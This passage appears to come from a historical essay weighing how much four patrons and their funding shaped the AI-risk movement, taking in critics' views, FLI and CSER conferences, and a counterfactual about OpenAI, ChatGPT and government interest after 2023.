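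Published opinions about the patrons' importance come mostly from participants and critics, since historians have hardly begun to write about the period. Torres and Ahmed think that the movement and its money were essential, though Ahmed's evidence is mainly from after 2017. Belfield explains the AI community's successes by its shared culture and the bargaining power of people with scarce skills, neither of which came from a donor. But his examples include the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, which FLI organised, and he worked at CSER, so he had little reason to look for donors' influence on his colleagues' achievements. Selman's explanation, that machines had started to see and hear, accounts well for researchers' growing worry but less well for the form it took.

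The estimates are much less reliable after 2017 because, without the patrons, AI itself might have developed more slowly. If OpenAI needed Musk's money, a product like ChatGPT might have arrived later or come from another company. Governments took AI risk seriously soon after ChatGPT made the technology famous. Without the four patrons, they might have had fewer experts to consult in 2023, but they might also not yet have had a reason to consult them.
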